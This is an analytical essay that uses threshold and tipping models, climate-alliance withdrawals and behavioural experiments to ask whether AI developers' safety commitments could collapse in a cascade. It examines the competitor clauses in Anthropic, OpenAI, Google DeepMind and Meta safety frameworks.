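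Five of the six groups changed after the poll gave players reason to expect that others would change too, even though the payoffs were the same as in the baseline. Faster feedback had little effect on the number of groups that changed, and it made players less willing to go first because they could quickly see that most others were still choosing blue. If AI developers face reinforcing choices, a public sign that several of them would like to drop a promise could matter as much as an actual defection. Prompt news that rivals are keeping their promises could discourage developers from dropping theirs.

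In both experiments, people who gained by matching one another behaved much as threshold models predict. The experiments cannot show that AI developers have the same incentive, because the experimenters created it by paying players to match. Nobody pays a developer to have the same safety policy as its rivals. A developer may still gain or lose from its rivals' choices, through lost sales or regulators' attention, but those effects could be weak or could even reward it for being different.

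### Climate pledges in finance

Insurers, banks and asset managers resemble AI developers more closely than residents or students do, because they are competitors that made voluntary promises in public. In the early 2020s many of them joined alliances backed by the United Nations and pledged to bring the greenhouse gas emissions linked to their business to net zero by 2050. Many of these members later withdrew from the alliances.

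The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance was the first to break up. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, left at the end of March 2023, citing the risk of breaching antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Zurich left a few days later. In mid-May, 23 American state attorneys general wrote to members questioning whether the alliance was legal, and by the end of the month Swiss Re, AXA and Allianz had also left. The alliance closed in 2024. The letter cannot have caused the first exits, which came before it, but Munich Re had already cited the same legal risk.

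The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 and had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Its members promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero emissions by 2050. The collapse began with exits in the United States, as Jessop, Withers and Azhar reported for Reuters in *ANALYSIS-Exodus by Wall Street banks from climate group worries advocates*. GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance* and Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025) give the dates when Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan left. Banks in Canada and Europe left later (ESG Dive, 2025), and a vote then ended the alliance, according to a notice from UNEP FI (2025), the UN body behind it.

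| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs leaves |
| Later in December 2024 | Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America leave |
| 2 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley leaves |
| 6 January 2025 | 142 members remain, with $64 trillion in assets |
| 7 January 2025 | JPMorgan Chase leaves, the last of the six largest US banks |
| By the end of January 2025 | Canada's six largest banks leave |
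| April 2025 | The alliance stops requiring targets strictly tied to 1.5°C of warming |
| July to early August 2025 | HSBC and Barclays leave, followed by UBS |
| 27 August 2025 | The alliance pauses its work and asks members to vote on ending membership |
| 3 October 2025 | Members vote to end the alliance, and it ceases operations immediately |

The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative stopped even more abruptly. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January 2025, and ESG Dive reports that the initiative suspended all its activities shortly afterwards. This was hardly a threshold cascade, because the initiative stopped work before many members could leave one after another.

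The American bank exits have an obvious common cause in political pressure. Republican politicians, many of them state attorneys general, had accused members of possible antitrust breaches for about two years, and Jessop and colleagues note that the pressure grew after Donald Trump won the November 2024 election. The six largest US banks all left between the election and his inauguration. The Texas attorney general had also been reviewing whether four of them were illegally boycotting the oil and gas industries, and GTR reports that his office announced the end of all four reviews within hours of JPMorgan's exit. Because the threat applied to every American member and leaving brought a visible reward, the banks could all have left even if none had paid attention to the others.

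The banks also appear to have influenced one another. Several large US banks threatened to leave in 2022, when they feared stricter rules, but stayed after the alliance made clear that it would impose no new requirements. They then remained through two years of political attacks. After Goldman Sachs left, the other five followed within 32 days. The day before JPMorgan left, Reuters described it as the last major American bank in the alliance. That was an uncomfortable position, because politicians who wanted to attack a large American member had only JPMorgan left to target.

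In this way, an outside threat can make the members' choices reinforce one another. The election probably lowered the banks' thresholds, and Goldman's exit then made it riskier for each remaining bank to stay. The banks largely avoided giving direct reasons, so nobody can say how much each effect contributed. But the political shock is better documented, and it explains why the exits began when they did.

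Imitation better explains what happened in Canada, where the six largest banks left within weeks of their American counterparts. The evidence is mixed even there, since several of those banks do a great deal of business in the United States and had their own reasons to fear its politicians.

The European banks are a useful test of whether each defection encouraged the next. Before the collapse, some of them had complained that American members were blocking stronger rules, according to Patrick McCully of the campaign group Reclaim Finance. If so, the Americans' departure should have made the alliance more attractive to those who remained, and McCully urged them to use the opportunity. Instead, the alliance loosened its temperature requirement in April, and three of Europe's largest banks left that summer. The American exits evidently did not strengthen the alliance, but the half-year gap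 between January and July suggests separate regional waves, each with its own mix of political pressure and other banks' example, rather than a single chain reaction.

Some members stayed much longer than others under the same pressure. When JPMorgan left, three small American banks remained: Amalgamated Bank, Areti Bank and Climate First Bank. They operated under the same federal government as the banks that had left, but they were less prominent targets, and Climate First, given its name, would have had trouble explaining a departure to its customers. By contrast, an analysis of fees from arranging loans and bonds in December 2024 found that each of the large American banks that had left by then earned more from fossil fuels than from green energy. A bank's willingness to stay therefore seems to have depended on its own business as well as on how many others had left.

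### What the abrupt exits had in common

The three alliances shared several features that may have made their members leave suddenly. Because all three broke up, showing that any of these features was the cause would require comparing them with similar alliances that survived.

All three groups faced a shared outside threat from politicians and lawyers in the United States, and it reached well beyond American companies. The European insurers left over American legal risk in 2023, two years before the large European banks did. The threat was also aimed at membership itself, since antitrust law concerns agreements between competitors. A company could therefore escape much of the danger by resigning, without changing how it did business.

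Large members were among the first to leave. The six American banks were only about 4% of the alliance by number, but Trellis' *Watch for these signs on whether banks remain serious about net zero* puts their combined assets at nearly $15 trillion, or about a fifth of the assets of all members before the exits began. The large companies may have left first only because they were the most tempting political targets, rather than because smaller ones were waiting for them to move. The fifteen banks in the table were only about a tenth of the peak membership. Even if others left too, the alliance ended because the remaining members voted to end it, not because members left one at a time until nobody remained. The vote also ended membership for those who would have stayed.

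Membership was public, so every exit became news and rivals could count the companies that remained. The Seoul commitments also have a public list of signatories, but a company can break its commitments without removing its name.

The banks also lost little by leaving. All six American banks said they still intended to reach net zero by 2050, and the alliance's umbrella organisation changed its rules around the new year so that companies could take part in its work without belonging to an alliance. Ulf Erlandsson, who runs a financial think tank, said some of the banks could "pretty easily say 'nothing has changed'". McCully expected them to weaken their climate targets later without announcing it. TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (October 2025) concluded that banks had made little progress on climate change or had weakened their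 efforts, though it did not attribute this to the exits.

A bank could therefore leave the alliance and keep its own climate targets, at least on paper. A developer that withdraws its pause pledge gives up the promise itself, so it should be slower to follow a rival than the banks were. But a developer can also weaken its pledge gradually, and it may then face as few consequences as the banks did when they left.

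## Why a rival's defection raises the cost of keeping a promise

The residents in Schelling's model left because they wanted neighbours like themselves. An AI developer has no obvious reason to want the same safety policy as its rivals, but it can still have a threshold if each rival's defection makes the developer's own promise harder to keep. The American banks faced this kind of pressure, since each exit from the climate alliance made staying riskier for the rest, whether or not they cared about being like the others.

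The economists Heal and Kunreuther (2010) observe that people can follow one another for very different reasons. Followers of fashion value being like others for its own sake, while investors who buy a share because others are buying it may take those purchases as a sign that the share is less risky. In both cases, one person's choice makes the same choice more attractive to the next. Heal and Kunreuther prove that if this effect never falls below some minimum size and the group is large enough, some of its members can tip the rest.

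### Hockey helmets

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a Newsweek report about ice hockey, written after the player Teddy Green had suffered a severe head injury. Players still chose not to wear helmets. Many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player called it foolish not to wear a helmet, but said he didn't "because the other guys don't". He thought nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one.

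Schelling graphed such problems with two curves, which show a person's payoff from each of two choices as more of the others make one of them. For AI developers, the horizontal axis would show how many rivals have defected, and the curves would show a developer's payoffs from keeping its promise and from defecting. At each point, the developer makes the choice with the higher payoff.

If the curves never cross, the same choice is best whatever the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma with many players, for example, the curve for defecting is always higher. Tipping requires the curves to cross, and the direction of the crossing also matters.

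| Few rivals have defected | Many rivals have defected | Result if all developers are alike |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping pays more | Keeping pays more | Nobody defects |
| Defecting pays more | Defecting pays more | Everyone defects, without any influence |
| Keeping pays more | Defecting pays more | Either everyone keeps the promise or everyone defects, and the group can tip |
| Defecting pays more | Keeping pays more | Some defect, and the rest keep the promise |

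Schelling uses people deciding whether to carry a visible weapon as an example of a group that can tip. Someone may prefer to be armed if everybody else is, and unarmed if nobody else is. In another of his examples, drivers deciding whether to keep a tow cable in the car settle at a mixture, because a cable is worth buying when few other cars have one and unnecessary when most do. The curves cross in both examples, but only the group with weapons has a critical mass.

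Real developers can also weaken a promise without abandoning it, and Schelling shows that a halfway option can affect the outcome even if nobody is still choosing it at the end. In one of his examples, a group remains at a poor outcome because nobody gains by moving alone to a better one. A third option leaves people slightly better off than the status quo even if they move alone, so they move to it, and once enough have done so, they gain more by moving on to the better outcome. The same process could also lead to a worse outcome. If mildly revising a safety policy benefits a developer even before others do the same, and each revision makes full withdrawal more attractive to rivals, developers could gradually abandon a promise that none of them would have abandoned outright.

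### A developer's threshold

A formula gives the threshold that these curves imply. Let *b* be the benefit to a developer of keeping its promise, such as customers' trust, staff who want to work there and a lower risk of accidents. Let *c* be the fixed cost of keeping it, *k* the number of rivals that have defected, and *d* the ground it loses to each of them by keeping its promise. The developer keeps its promise as long as *b* ≥ *c* + *dk*.

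Suppose *b* is 10, *c* is 4 and *d* is 2. With three defectors, the cost is 4 + (3 × 2) = 10, which equals the benefit, so the developer stays. With four, the cost is 12 and the developer leaves, so its threshold is four. In general, the threshold is the first whole number above (*b* − *c*)/*d*.

The ground lost, *d*, includes only the loss that a developer could avoid by defecting, because only that loss gives it a reason to defect. A rival that skips safety tests may take customers from every other company, including those that also skip the tests. Suppose that a developer loses 3 from each rival's defection if it keeps its promise, and 1 if it has defected itself. Then *d* is the difference, 2, which is the value used above.

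| Rivals that have defected | Payoff from keeping the promise | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −3 | −3 |
| 4 | −6 | −4 |
| 5 | −9 | −5 |

If each defection cost the developer 3 whether it kept its promise or broke it, *d* would be zero. The developer would lose just as much money, but the defections would never give it a reason to follow. Evidence that careless rivals hurt a careful company therefore does not show that the company will copy them.

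According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by three researchers then at OpenAI, the fixed cost includes testing, collecting better data, studying a system's effects on society and turning down some profitable products. The benefit depends partly on customers, who will pay more for a safer product only if they can tell that it is safer, and most can't tell with complex AI systems.

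The ground a company loses depends on how much it would gain by being first. An early leader can secure scarce chips, data and researchers, and its users may find it hard to switch later. But companies that arrive late can build on the leader's research and learn from its experience of the market, and some economists argue that these advantages are often larger than the leader's. If that is true of AI, *d* is small and thresholds are high. A company far ahead of its rivals also has less reason to trade safety for speed than one whose rivals are close behind.

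The formula can also produce the thresholds that the earlier example assumed for its ten developers. If *c* is 4 and *d* is 2 for all of them, four developers with a *b* of 8 have a threshold of three. Developers with a *b* of 10, 12, 14 and 16 have thresholds of four, five, six and seven. Three defections are enough to start a chain that leads eight of the ten to defect, even though none of the eight cares about being like the others.

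The number of developers also affects whether a group can tip. Suppose identical developers would each abandon a commitment once four rivals had done so. In a group of four, each developer has only three rivals, so none would ever reach that threshold. With a fifth developer, universal defection becomes stable as well as universal compliance, because each developer would then have four defecting rivals. Schelling found that a larger group can likewise have two stable outcomes where a smaller one has only one, provided that payoffs depend on the number of people who make a choice and not on their share of the group. If a developer's losses depend on the defectors' market share, a few small new companies would change little.

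### When a rival's defection helps those that stay

A defection can also benefit the developers that keep their promises, because customers and researchers who want a careful company have one fewer to choose from. Let *r* be the reputation that a developer keeping its promise gains from each rival's defection. The condition for keeping the promise then becomes *b* + *rk* ≥ *c* + *dk*.

If *r* is 3 and the other numbers are the same as before, each defection raises the developer's cost of keeping the promise by 2 and the benefit by 3, so it never leaves. A second developer that gains no reputation but is otherwise identical starts in the same position, with the benefit exceeding the cost by 6. After four defections, the benefit exceeds the cost by 10 for the first developer but falls 2 short for the second, which leaves. The number of defectors alone is therefore not enough to predict what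 a company will do next.

A smaller gain in reputation only delays defection. If *r* is 1, the developer leaves at seven defectors instead of four. The gains may also run out if customers notice the first two defections but hardly notice later ones. If *r* is 3 for the first two defections and zero afterwards, the developer's position improves at first, then worsens by 2 with each further defection, and it leaves at seven. A company that has become more outspoken about safety as its rivals retreated could therefore still have a threshold.

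When *r* is larger than *d* for every developer, defection limits itself, as the purchase of tow cables does. For example, ten identical developers might have a *b* of 1.5, a *c* of 4, a *d* of 2 and an *r* of 3. If all the others keep their promises, a developer gains 1.5 by keeping its own, at a cost of 4, so some developers defect. Once three have defected, keeping the promise brings 10.5 and costs 10, so the other seven keep theirs. A fourth defector would still see three other defectors, and would do better to return to its promise. A mass retreat therefore cannot happen in such an industry, even though developers respond strongly to one another.

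### When defection pays from the start

If *c* is larger than *b*, a developer defects even when every rival keeps its promise. If this is true of all the developers, they all defect without a cascade, even if their announcements come months apart because companies revise policies on different schedules.

Schelling points out that a group can gain by cooperating even when each member would do better to defect. Suppose keeping a promise adds 3 to a developer's payoff but also subtracts 4, and each rival's defection subtracts another 3 whether or not the developer keeps its promise. If all ten developers defect, each has a payoff of −27. If two keep their promises while the other eight defect, those two get −25 each. But either could raise its payoff to −24 by defecting while the other kept its promise. The pair would need a way to enforce their agreement, such as a penalty for leaving.

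A rise in costs and a cascade can also work together. Suppose that *c* rises from 4 to 9 for all ten developers in the earlier example, perhaps because safety tests become much slower. The four developers with a *b* of 8 defect at once. The four with a *b* of 10 to 16 could have borne the higher cost by itself, but they now also have to compete with four defectors, so they leave in the next round. The rise in *c* directly accounts for half of the eight defections, and rivals' influence accounts for the other half.

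In an example from Heal and Kunreuther's 2010 paper, ten players each choose whether to take part in something, and one who would leave anyway causes the other nine, who would otherwise stay, to leave too. A player who takes part gets one unit for every other player who does, so each gets 9 if everyone takes part. A player who stays out gets a fixed amount, which is 0.91 for player 1, 1.82 for player 2 and so on up to 9.1 for player 10.

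Player 10 gains 0.1 by leaving. Player 9 now gets 8 from taking part but would get 8.19 by staying out, so it leaves too. The same calculation leads player 8 to leave, then player 7, until nobody takes part. Players 1 to 9 all end up with less than the 9 units they started with, and player 1 loses nearly everything. Player 10 starts the collapse because its alternative is slightly better than cooperation, even though it has no more influence than any other player.

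### When others' carelessness makes precautions less useful

A rival's carelessness can make a promise less worthwhile to keep even if the rival takes no customers. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) examines airlines deciding whether to screen baggage for bombs. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags may still receive an unscreened bag from another airline. This happened in 1988, when terrorists checked in a bag in Malta and airline staff transferred it at Frankfurt and London without inspecting it. The bomb inside destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie.

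In one numerical example, two airlines each stand to lose 1,000 if a bomb explodes on board. An airline that does not screen bags has a 10% chance of accepting a bomb from one of its own passengers. If the other airline does not screen, there is also a 20% chance that a bomb arrives from that airline. Screening costs 95. If the other airline screens, screening reduces an airline's expected loss by 100, so it is worth the cost. If the other airline does not, screening reduces the expected loss by only 80, because a bomb from the other airline might destroy the plane anyway. Each airline therefore screens if the other does and not otherwise. The expected cost to each is 95 if both screen and 280 if neither does.

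Whether the airlines screen depends on the price of screening. Below 80, each screens whatever the other does. Between 80 and 100, either both screen or neither does, and one airline's decision can tip the other. Above 100, neither screens, even though both would be better off if both did as long as the price is below 280, which makes that range a prisoner's dilemma. A rise in costs can therefore turn an industry where one firm can tip the others into one where every firm defects whatever the others do.

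The effect is stronger on a computer network, where an intruder who gets into one unprotected machine can often reach all the others. With the same probabilities and losses, protecting a computer is worth 100 if all the others are protected, but only about 13, by Kunreuther and Heal's formula, if nine others are unprotected.

AI developers could face something similar if one company's accident led governments to restrict the whole industry. A careful developer would then suffer for a careless rival's mistake, and its own precautions would protect it less. But the airline result depends on the assumption that a second disaster adds no further loss. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in a later paper also called *Interdependent Security*, let losses add up instead. In their equations for the airline problem, an airline's precautions then keep their full value whatever the others do, so no airline's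 choice affects another's.

Both kinds of loss exist in AI. A developer that has an accident pays for the lawsuits and loses customers, however many accidents its rivals have. A ban on the whole industry or a global catastrophe would hurt a developer about equally whether one company had caused it or several. The airline model therefore applies to developers only as far as they fear losses the whole industry would share.

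Heal and Kunreuther also describe problems in which tipping is impossible because one person's precautions make other people's less necessary. Vaccination is an example, since someone surrounded by vaccinated people has little to gain from a vaccine. Research is another, since companies can benefit from a competitor's discoveries without paying for them. Some safety work by AI developers probably fits this pattern. A developer that has relied on its rivals' published methods has more reason to do the research itself if those rivals stop publishing.

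### More competitors and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success somewhere in between, depending on how hostile the teams are.

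The table applies their formulas to teams whose capability ranges from 0 to 2 and who consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors increase the risk because a team suffers from its own low safety only if it wins. Each of two equally matched teams has a good chance of success to lose by cutting safety, since it wins half the time, while each of five wins only a fifth of the time and so has less to lose. The effect can reverse if capability matters much more than cutting safety and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

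Knowing capabilities usually increases the risk as well. A team that knows it is weak will see that it must cut safety to have a chance. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, because a leader with a small lead must cut safety to stay in front. But when the teams are not very hostile and skill matters little, the race can be safer if they know one another's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

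This model explains pressure on safety without a tipping point. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the final level of safety in small steps, each cutting a little in response to the others' cuts. In their formulas, the risk changes smoothly as teams become more hostile or skill matters less, with no critical mass at which it jumps. A race could therefore wear down safety commitments gradually, but a sudden collapse requires something more, such as payoff curves that cross.

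The information in their model concerns how capable rivals are, not whether they keep their promises. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) presents a preliminary model in which two companies choose when to release a system, and the first to release takes the larger share of the market. Both release too early, but promises to wait can hold if each company can observe the other's promise and detect a breach. Developers may therefore be safer if they can verify one another's precautions but know little about one another's progress. That combination would be hard to arrange, because a safety test of a new AI model usually reveals its capabilities.

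### A race between pairs of players

The models above rest on assumptions about how people respond to competition. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these assumptions on people recruited online. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, each playing a technology company in a race against one other participant. In every round, each company chose either safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

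The player with more steps at the end won a prize of 100 units, and players who tied split it. But a winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, with a cap of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

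Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: players would choose unsafe development less often with a cap of 90% than with one of 60%, and their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose unsafe development 56.4% of the time with the 90% cap and 55.8% with the 60% cap, and those who took bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose it. The researchers then added the 10% cap, with which players chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time.

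The clearest pattern in the exploratory analysis was that players responded to their opponent's last choice. In one of the simpler models, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. An exploratory result like this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, and it depends somewhat on the method. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout the race, the link was smaller for players who had just chosen safe development and narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

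The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker still, although it gives the paper its title. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models (*p* = 0.048 and 0.113). When a player had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, the estimate was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to continue. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that each move depends on everything that happened earlier in the race, so these associations do not show that one move caused the next.

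The payoffs help explain why players might respond to each other. Within a round, unsafe development earned 1.4 units more than safe development whatever the opponent did. On Schelling's graph these payoffs would form two parallel lines, so players would have no reason to copy an opponent. The prize gave them a reason, because a single unsafe round was enough to win against an opponent who always played safe, while a player whose opponent took many risks had to take many as well. For AI developers, this suggests that *d* depends on how much of the reward goes to whoever finishes first.

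The game left out much of what might keep a real developer to its promise. Players had made no promise and gained no reputation by being careful. An unsafe choice reduced the opponent's payoff by 0.4 units in that round and could make them lose the prize, but only the player who had played unsafe risked a setback, and nobody outside the race could be harmed. All the players faced the same competition, so the experiment cannot show how much safer they would have been without it.

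A two-player game also cannot show how people respond to the share of their peers who defect. With one rival, that share is either 0% or 100%, so players with thresholds of 10% and 90% behave identically. A player may also respond to an unsafe opponent with unsafe play as retaliation, to make that opponent behave better. In an industry of ten companies, a developer that retaliated against one defector by dropping its own promise would also hurt the eight that had kept theirs.

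Researchers would need larger groups to measure thresholds. They could give each player nine rivals, have a computer control some of them, and vary how many of those played unsafe, much as Centola and colleagues varied the number of confederates. If most players switched at about the same number, the group would have the steep curve that a cascade needs. If they switched at widely different numbers, or became more careful as others became less so, a few defections would be much less likely to cause a collapse.

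## Safety policies that depend on what competitors do

Some AI developers have written competitor clauses, which are passages that make a commitment depend on what other developers do. A clause is weaker evidence of a developer's threshold than behaviour would be, because the developer may defect before its policy allows or keep its commitment after the policy no longer requires it. But rivals can read the clause, so it may affect what they do.

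### Anthropic's early exceptions

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how Anthropic's competitor clause changed. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was "a clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help to prevent it. A competitor that skipped its safety tests would not have met this condition, so on paper Anthropic was promising to keep its restrictions however many ordinary rivals dropped theirs.

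The October 2024 version was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk. In Schelling's terms, Anthropic's written threshold was now a single defector, though only a developer with very capable models counted.

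The clause permitted a retreat but did not require one. Still, a developer that uses a published exception can argue that it followed its policy, so it may lose less trust than if it had broken a promise. In the threshold formula, the clause reduces the benefit of keeping the promise as soon as one rival qualifies.

Anthropic otherwise kept its strict if-then rules until February 2026, but Williams and Freund note that the exception made them all conditional in principle. Many people still believed the pause pledge was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

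### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the implied pause pledge and divided the policy's safety measures into two groups. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, such as maintaining its existing ASL-3 protections. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" these alone. For the most capable models, they include security that could probably stop a foreign government from stealing the weights. The old policy had presented some of these recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments.

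Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on every developer, so one company's precautions cannot make the world safe. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

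Anthropic acknowledged that no developer had yet paused while others continued, but thought that situation likely enough to prepare for. It was acting on a forecast, much like Schelling's homeowners who sold before their neighbourhood had changed.

The collective action argument alone does not show that Anthropic faces a choice that can tip. A company in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same argument, and it would defect even if every rival were careful. But Anthropic also promises in its policy to be strict if its competitors are, which makes sense only if Anthropic does better by matching a careful rival than by undercutting it.

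A second reason had less to do with competitors. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. The company therefore had an incentive to conclude that its models were still below the threshold, which could mislead the public about the risk. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained Anthropic's reasoning in a blog post. According to Williams and Freund, he stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and argued that the highest standards of security are not currently possible.

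Events just before the rewrite make this pressure easy to believe. Under one of the old thresholds, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

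Anthropic's promises were becoming harder to keep as its models improved, and it might have rewritten them the same way even if every rival had kept its own. Because Anthropic cited both this difficulty and its rivals' behavior, the rewrite is poor evidence of how strongly it responds to competitors.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it as the best of three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, but it believed it would lose its influence by doing so. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception when the time came, but would then have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk. The third option, which it chose, was to drop the pledge openly and publish more about its risks. Williams and Freund were less troubled than other critics partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause.

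The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also doubts that developers will follow their policies to the letter. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he expects a developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find another way around it. He expects developers to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically has not. He would still prefer them to honour thresholds that seem not to matter in a particular case.

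### Three scenarios

Most of the current clauses that depend on competitors are in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. They describe three scenarios, the first two of which involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
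|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
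| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The promise in the first scenario depends on how capable rivals are, so it ends when a competitor catches up, even a very careful one. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a leader has room to be safe only while its lead lasts.

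In the second scenario, a single defector is enough to release Anthropic from its promise. If Anthropic faced five competitors with highly capable models and four were excellent on safety, the fifth's defection would still release it. Its threshold is therefore one, the lowest possible for a developer that would keep a promise if everyone else did.

Anthropic also needs strong evidence about each competitor, so a careful competitor that cannot prove it is careful has the same effect as a careless one. If there are four such competitors, and each has an independent 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all four are careful is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If Anthropic can confirm a careful competitor's precautions only 80% of the time, the chance that the scenario applies falls to (0.9 × 0.8)⁴, or about 27%. With eight competitors, that chance is about 7%.

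The appendix contains no promise to delay if several companies are at the frontier and at least one is careless. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and wrote that it would "strongly consider" doing so in cases the appendix does not cover. If it goes ahead despite high risk across the industry, and justifies this partly by the risks that other companies' models already pose, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe its efforts to bring about regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the risk report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees can choose most of the board. These rules make a retreat slower and more visible without preventing it.

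In the third scenario, competitors have the opposite influence, because an improvement by just one of them is enough to make Anthropic try to match it. Williams and Freund welcomed this promise and hoped that other companies would copy it. But it covers only safeguards that would cost Anthropic about as much as they cost its competitor, or less, and it does not require Anthropic to stop work while it catches up. The promise could spread a better way of blocking dangerous requests, for example, but probably not a long pause.

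### A different starting point

Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite reversed Anthropic's starting position. Anthropic had begun with demanding safeguards that it could lower if competitors were lax. Under the new policy, it begins with more modest safeguards and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

A two-company example shows how much this matters. Suppose both companies have the 2024 clause and strict safeguards. Neither gives the other a reason to loosen its safeguards, so both stay strict. Now suppose that both start with modest safeguards, and each promises to adopt strict ones once it has strong evidence that the other has done so. Neither ever gets that evidence, so both keep their modest safeguards. The companies are equally willing to match each other in both cases, but in the second case neither is required to adopt strict safeguards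 first.

Anthropic's promise to be strict while it is in the lead could break this deadlock, because Anthropic would not be waiting for another company to be strict first. However, the promise lapses when Anthropic loses its lead, which is when a rival with a similar clause would be looking for a strict company to match. The deadlock would then break only if Anthropic stayed strict for a time without being obliged to, or if the rival committed itself before catching up.

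### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could reduce the safeguards it required for the same kind of risk. It would first have to confirm that the release had happened and judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they were stronger.

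One careless rival is enough to trigger this clause too, but the clause limits how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards. Suppose every developer scores 8 out of 10 for its safeguards, and one drops to 3. Others with the same clause could drop to 4, but no lower. If the first company later drops to 1, they could drop to 2. The minimum for the careful companies therefore depends on the least careful one and can keep falling. The condition about overall risk should prevent some of these reductions, but it may be easy to satisfy, since each company can argue that its own change adds little to an existing danger.

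Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was less specific. The company wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less if only some developers adopt them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted them too. The reasoning is like that of the airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. If thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from a careless company, Google DeepMind's security does less to protect the public. But Google DeepMind did not specify how many careless rivals would be too many or how it would decide, so nobody could calculate a threshold from the clause.

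Meta's framework of the same month could have a similar effect. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if Meta could not reduce the risk. Once a competitor had made the same ability widely available, Meta's model would no longer uniquely enable the catastrophe. A single release by another company could thus remove Meta's reason to stop, even if Meta's policy stayed the same.

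### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

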